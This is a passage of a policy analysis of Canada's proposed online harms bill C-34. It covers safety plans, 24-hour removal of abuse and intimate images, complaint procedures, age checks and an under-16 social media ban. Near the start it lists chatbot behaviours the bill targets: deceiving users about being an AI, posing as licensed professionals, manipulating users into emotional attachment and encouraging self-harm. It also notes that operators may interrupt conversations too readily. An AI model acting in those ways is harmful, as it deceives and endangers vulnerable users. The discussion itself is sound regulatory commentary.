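Operators must also describe in their plans any criteria they use to decide whether to report content to the police when it suggests someone may kill or seriously injure another person. They must state how many reports they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version must leave out the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation. C-34's section on plans does not require operators to have such criteria, but an operator without them would have to leave that part of its plan empty, which would expose it to criticism after a killing.

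Chatbot operators have their own duty to act responsibly. They must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content. They must also reduce the risk of four kinds of harmful behaviour, to which regulations could add:

- posing as a human in a way likely to mislead the user, or otherwise deceiving people about being an AI;
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that a user could be expected to rely on;
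- using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may lead the user to withdraw from other people or from reality;
- encouraging self-harm, suicide or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

A chatbot that plays a detective at the user's request would not normally be in the first group, because the user knows it is a chatbot. The third group is harder to apply. A companion app that sends "I miss you" every evening encourages attachment, but it may be hard to show that this could make a particular kind of user withdraw from friends.

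The crisis rule is stricter. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and offers contact with a human. The rule omits the word "adequate", so it seems to require success every time, not just a reasonable effort. Cautious operators will probably interrupt too often, for instance when a novelist is writing a suicidal character's lines. The bill does not specify how long the interruption must last, so the chatbot could presumably give a helpline number and then continue.

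C-34 is vaguer about chatbots in other respects. The chatbot sections have no list of factors for judging adequacy and no clause protecting users' expression, although the *Highlights* page presents that protection as applying to all regulated services. Users can flag harmful content, harmful behaviour or a failure to respond to a crisis, but the operator only has to confirm receipt. A social media plan must report the volume of harmful content on the service, but a chatbot plan only has to report the number of flags. Many users will not flag a chatbot that encourages their eating disorder, because they may welcome the encouragement.

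### Proposals to change the plans

Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary wants C-34 to state what safety plans must address, and MediaPolicy.ca reports that she listed "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards" for the heritage committee. The bill already requires much information about moderation. But its section on social media plans doesn't mention recommender systems, even though the government justifies the scheme by pointing to algorithms that spread harmful content. An operator could fill its plan with figures on flags and deletions and say little about why users saw the content. Laidlaw's amendment would make that much harder. Miller did not respond to it at the committee.

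OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, is more concerned about how safety measures could harm users. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler summarizes testimony by the group's executive director, Matt Hatfield, on 17 November 2026. The group wants operators to assess whether their measures have a proportionate effect on privacy and expression. Under its proposal, the Commission would have to do the same, with written reasons, when it reviews plans, issues orders or publishes guidance.

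The two proposals complement each other. Laidlaw's amendment would require a service that stopped recommending posts about eating disorders to explain the change, and OpenMedia's would require it to consider whether people in recovery could still find one another. Operators would be assessing themselves, and some would no doubt write that every measure was proportionate. The Commission's written reasons would be more valuable, because users and courts could see how it had weighed safety against lawful speech.

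## The 24-hour removal duty and the duty to protect children

Both bills require operators to block child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content for everyone in Canada, normally within 24 hours. Operators have much more choice about how to handle other harmful content. Sections 67 to 71 of C-63 set out the procedure, and C-34 repeats it almost word for word for social media services. The duty does not apply to chatbots or to the "online services" that C-34 adds. It also applies only to access within Canada, so an operator could block a Toronto woman's intimate image there while her relatives in London can still see it.

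### What starts the clock

Under Bill C-63, an operator that finds the content itself has 24 hours to remove it, starting when the operator "identifies" it. The operator needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that the content belongs to one of the two categories. In Canadian law, that means a reasonable possibility based on facts, not a probability.

The bill does not specify whether content counts as identified when software flags it. If a filter flags an image at 2 a.m. and a moderator first opens it at 10 a.m., the operator will probably argue that the 24 hours began at 10. Regulations should settle this, because otherwise a long review queue would postpone the deadline.

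When a user flags the content, the 24 hours start with the flag, even if no one at the company has seen it. The operator must make an initial assessment and can dismiss the flag only if it is trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith, or if someone has already flagged the same content and further assessment is unnecessary. The second ground stops users from keeping cleared content offline by flagging it repeatedly. If neither ground applies, the operator must block the content.

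The operator does not have to suspect anything in this second case. A user might flag a nude scene from an obscure film, honestly mistaking it for a leaked private recording. The operator may recognize the film, but an honest mistake is not bad faith and the flag is hardly trivial. Operators would probably stretch "frivolous" to cover flags that are plainly wrong, though the wording gives little support for that reading.

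### No duty to search

Under section 7 of C-63, the Act does not require operators to search their services proactively for harmful content, and C-34 keeps this rule. The rule avoids the general monitoring that the government proposed in 2021, but it also means that the 24-hour removal period may never start. An abuse video could stay on a service for two years without any breach of the removal duty if nobody flags it and the operator never looks for it.

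Operators have a reason not to look for abuse material, because they must remove any they find within 24 hours. The duty to act responsibly weakens this incentive, since an operator that made no effort to find such material could hardly claim that its measures were adequate.

The one exception in both bills is that regulations may require operators to use technology that prevents users from uploading child sexual abuse material. The obvious method is hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known abuse images. It works well for copies but misses new images, including AI-generated ones. The exception covers the whole category, so regulations could also target written material and posts that identify survivors. Software for detecting those would have to estimate whether each upload qualifies, and would make many more mistakes than hash matching.

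A person whose upload is wrongly blocked might have no remedy. The rules on notices and appeals apply to content that the operator identifies "on the service", and a blocked upload never appears there.

The exception does not cover intimate images of adults. Neither bill expressly requires an operator that blocks one copy of such an image to look for others, so a victim may have to flag every new upload.

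### One deepfake from start to finish

Suppose a former classmate posts a realistic fake nude of Nadia, a student, on a regulated photo-sharing app. Nadia flags it the next morning.

| When | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 p.m. | The classmate posts the image | None yet |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Nadia flags it | The 24 hours start |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. at the latest | The app blocks the image in Canada and notifies both of them, or dismisses the flag and notifies Nadia | 24 hours, unless regulations change it |
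| The following days | Both can argue about whether the image fits the definition | Left to regulations |
| After that | The app decides and notifies both | "As soon as feasible", unless regulations set a limit for the decision |
| If either of them asks | Both can argue again, and the app reconsiders | Left to regulations for the arguments; "as soon as feasible" for the decision, unless regulations set a limit |

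The image could be public for 37 hours without the app breaching the duty. If the app's own software had identified it at 11 p.m. on Monday, the deadline would have come ten hours earlier. C-63 would have let cabinet shorten or lengthen the 24-hour limit and set different limits for the two categories.

At the decision stage, the app must decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the image is non-consensual intimate content. Belief is a higher standard than suspicion, but the definition requires only that it be reasonable to suspect a lack of consent, so the classmate cannot win just by showing that Nadia might have agreed. That seems right for a sexual deepfake, which few people would want a classmate to publish.

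The procedure gives a right to be heard only to the person who posted the content and the person who flagged it. If Nadia's roommate flags the image, the roommate has a right to receive the notices and make arguments, but Nadia does not. If the app finds the image itself, it has to hear only from the classmate who posted it. The bill should give the person in the picture a say, because she usually knows best whether she consented.

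If the app's operator decides that the image does not fit the definition, the duty to block it ends. Neither bill requires the operator to put the image back.

### Complaints to the Commission

Under sections 81 and 82 of C-63, anyone in Canada could have complained to the Commission that content on a regulated service belonged to one of the two categories. The Commission could have dismissed the complaint on the same grounds an operator can use to dismiss a flag. Otherwise it would have had to order the operator to block the content without delay, before hearing from the person who posted it. After hearing both sides, it would have made the block permanent if there were reasonable grounds to believe the complaint, or let the interim order lapse if there were not.

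The bill sets no deadline for the Commission but requires it to act as quickly as fairness allows. The Commission only has to notify and hear the poster if it has their contact details, which the operator can share only with the poster's consent. Anonymous posters who want to defend their content may therefore have to identify themselves to the Commission.

C-34 keeps this process but lets people complain only after using their "best efforts" to resolve the matter with the operator, by flagging the content and requesting reconsideration. The Government of Canada calls the Commission a "secondary recourse mechanism". The condition should spare the new regulator thousands of complaints that a platform could have resolved in a day.

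But it could hurt some victims. Suppose the app hears both sides, wrongly decides the deepfake is a parody nobody would believe, and puts it back. Under C-63, Nadia could have gone straight to the Commission for an interim order. Under C-34, she may first have to wait for the app to reconsider, and nothing requires the app to block the image in the meantime. Regulations will list factors for judging best efforts, and they should treat a request for reconsideration as enough. If the app had dismissed her flag at the start, there would be no decision for it to reconsider, and she could presumably complain at once.

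### False flags and slow removals

The procedure invites abuse by people who want lawful content removed. A former partner could flag an adult performer's own videos, or a political group could flag a sex educator's illustrations as child sexual abuse material. The operator can dismiss a flag made in bad faith, but it has only a day to recognize one. It may face a penalty for wrongly leaving content up, but not for wrongly blocking it. C-63 also has no penalty for people who lie when they flag content. Blocked content stays down while both sides make their case. Nobody yet knows how long that will take, and a performer may lose income the whole time.

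Delay causes a different kind of harm, because other people can save and repost an image within minutes, and no later decision can undo that. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection is a charity whose Project Arachnid searches the web for abuse images and sends removal notices to companies. In 2021, it reported that the median removal time was about 24 hours, but a tenth of the images stayed up for more than a month.

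Those figures are five years old and concern notices from specialists, so they are a poor guide to how companies treat flags from teenagers. Still, they suggest that 24 hours is achievable for clear cases and that a deadline would matter most for the slowest companies. Some of those companies may be too small for C-34 to cover unless cabinet designates them.

The closest foreign comparison is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law enacted in May 2025 that covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must come from the person depicted or someone acting for them. It must include a signature, contact details and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that the person depicted did not consent.

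The US law therefore screens requests more carefully at the start, while the Canadian bills offer more protection afterwards. The US law does not require platforms to hear from the person who posted the image or to reconsider a decision. It also protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith, which gives them even less reason to check.

Many of the platforms that C-34 would cover also operate in the United States, so they already need a fast removal process. This weakens any claim that a short deadline is unworkable for them, although cutting the deadline from 48 hours to 24 would leave less time for checking.

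A temporary block within 24 hours is the right default for intimate images, because a mistaken block usually harms the poster less than a delay harms the victim. But C-34 should do more to correct mistakes. It could have operators ask people who flag intimate content whether they are the person shown, as the US law effectively does, without refusing flags from friends. It could also require operators to restore content they have cleared, and set a short deadline for the first decision.

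### Design features for children

The duty to protect children took up only three short sections of C-63. Section 65 would have required operators to build in any design features, "such as age appropriate design", that regulations specified. Another section gave account options for children, parental controls and privacy settings for children as examples. The Commission could also have published guidelines, but only for information.

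Until regulations were in place, an operator could have complied with the duty to protect children without doing anything. C-63 also didn't say how a service would know which users were under 18, the bill's definition of a child, and privacy settings for children are of little use if children can claim to be adults.

C-34 extends the design duty to every regulated service, including chatbots, and again leaves the design features to regulations. These features could come from the Children's Privacy Code, which Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne launched for comment in October 2026. Griffin reports in *‘Waiting too long’* (2026) that, under the code, organizations should communicate with children in an age-appropriate way and not profile or manipulate them. Dufresne says he needs more enforcement powers. Regulations under C-34 could make similar rules binding on platforms.

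### Age checks and the minimum age of 16

C-34 also adds two kinds of age check that C-63 did not expressly require. First, an operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that its service provides access to pornography must verify or estimate users' ages well enough to reduce the risk that children will see it. This applies to general social networks that allow pornography as well as to dedicated sites. The operator may use the personal information it collects only for the age check, and must protect it and then destroy it.

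A separate bill, S-209, would also restrict minors' access to online pornography. It passed the Senate in April 2026, and the House, with the government's support, has sent it to a different committee. Geist warns in *The Age Verification Bill That Won't Die* (2026) that the two bills define pornography differently and carry separate penalties, and that S-209 could let the Commission seek orders to block websites. Parliament should choose one set of rules, since a site could otherwise comply with one law and break the other.

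Operators of social media services that cabinet specifies must use the second age check, which must be designed to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. The same privacy conditions apply. The rule covers only accounts, so a 14-year-old could still watch public videos on a service that does not require a login, though she might lose protections that depend on an account, such as parental controls.

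The Commission may exempt a service that provides "adequate safeguards" for children. Cabinet may set criteria for this but does not have to. On its *Highlights* page, the government describes the test as showing that the product is "safe for children", which sounds considerably stricter.

### The dispute over the under-16 rule

The House heritage committee had considered a social media ban before it began reviewing C-34. According to Geist's *The Wrong Ban* (2026), the committee's June report recommended banning targeted advertising to children but did not recommend a social media ban. The government proposed a social media ban but not a ban on targeted advertising to children.

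One of the main objections is privacy, because a service has to check adults' ages too in order to keep out 15-year-olds. Geist told the committee that tens of millions of Canadians might have to prove their age, either with identity documents that hackers could steal or with face scans that cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Face scans are also less accurate for some racialized groups. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to clear most adults using their search and posting history, and to demand a document or scan only from people who seem close to 16. That would be more convenient, but it relies on the tracking that privacy advocates already dislike.

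The checks may not keep many children out, either. Australia has had a similar ban for about a year, and Schuler cites studies finding that 70 to 85 percent of under-16s there still use social media. LeBrun notes in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* (2026) that, according to Australia's own report, over 80 percent of young people still use restricted platforms. These figures do not show whether children spend less time online or see less harmful content, but they are discouraging, given that the rule imposes age checks on everyone else.

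The ban also carries a constitutional risk. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law in August 2026, in part because parents had no say, according to Geist. C-34 gives parents no say either. The French decision does not bind Canadian courts, and the Canadian government says its rule complies with the Charter. The exemption should help the government's case, because a court will ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. It would help much less if no service could get one when the ban began.

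MediaPolicy.ca describes the plan as "ban first, exempt later": services would have to exclude under-16s until the Commission approved their safety plans, and the Commission might not be running when the ban starts. A service might therefore check millions of users' ages and then receive an exemption that made the checks unnecessary. Geist reports that the Conservative MP Tamara Kronis objected in the House that restrictions described as temporary have no expiry date.

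Emily Laidlaw proposed delaying the ban until the Commission can review safety plans and grant exemptions. OpenMedia would prefer to drop the age limits, but at a minimum wants no young person removed until the Commission has decided what counts as good practice. Geist would remove the ban from the bill, put safety standards in the Act and restrict younger users' access only on platforms that fail to meet them.

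The government's replies have been inconsistent. Liberal MP Brendan Hanley called the scheme an "earned exemption model" rather than a blanket ban, while fellow Liberal Guillaume Deschênes-Thériault said the approach was to ban under-16s from having accounts. When Miller was asked in the House what standards would earn an exemption, he said the way to protect children was "to make sure we have a regulator in place" to write the guidelines, according to Geist's *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026). His answer is a reason to create the Commission quickly, but not to start the ban before the Commission is ready.

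Laidlaw's proposal is the most practical of the three. Its main drawback is that children would stay on unsafe services for longer, and platforms might use the time to stall. Parliament could limit both problems by setting a date, after the Commission opens, when the ban would take effect for every specified service that had not earned an exemption. Cabinet might achieve a similar result without an amendment by waiting to specify services, since the age rule applies only to those it specifies. When the minister testified, Conservative members did not ask the officials beside him how they would avoid starting the ban before exemptions were available.
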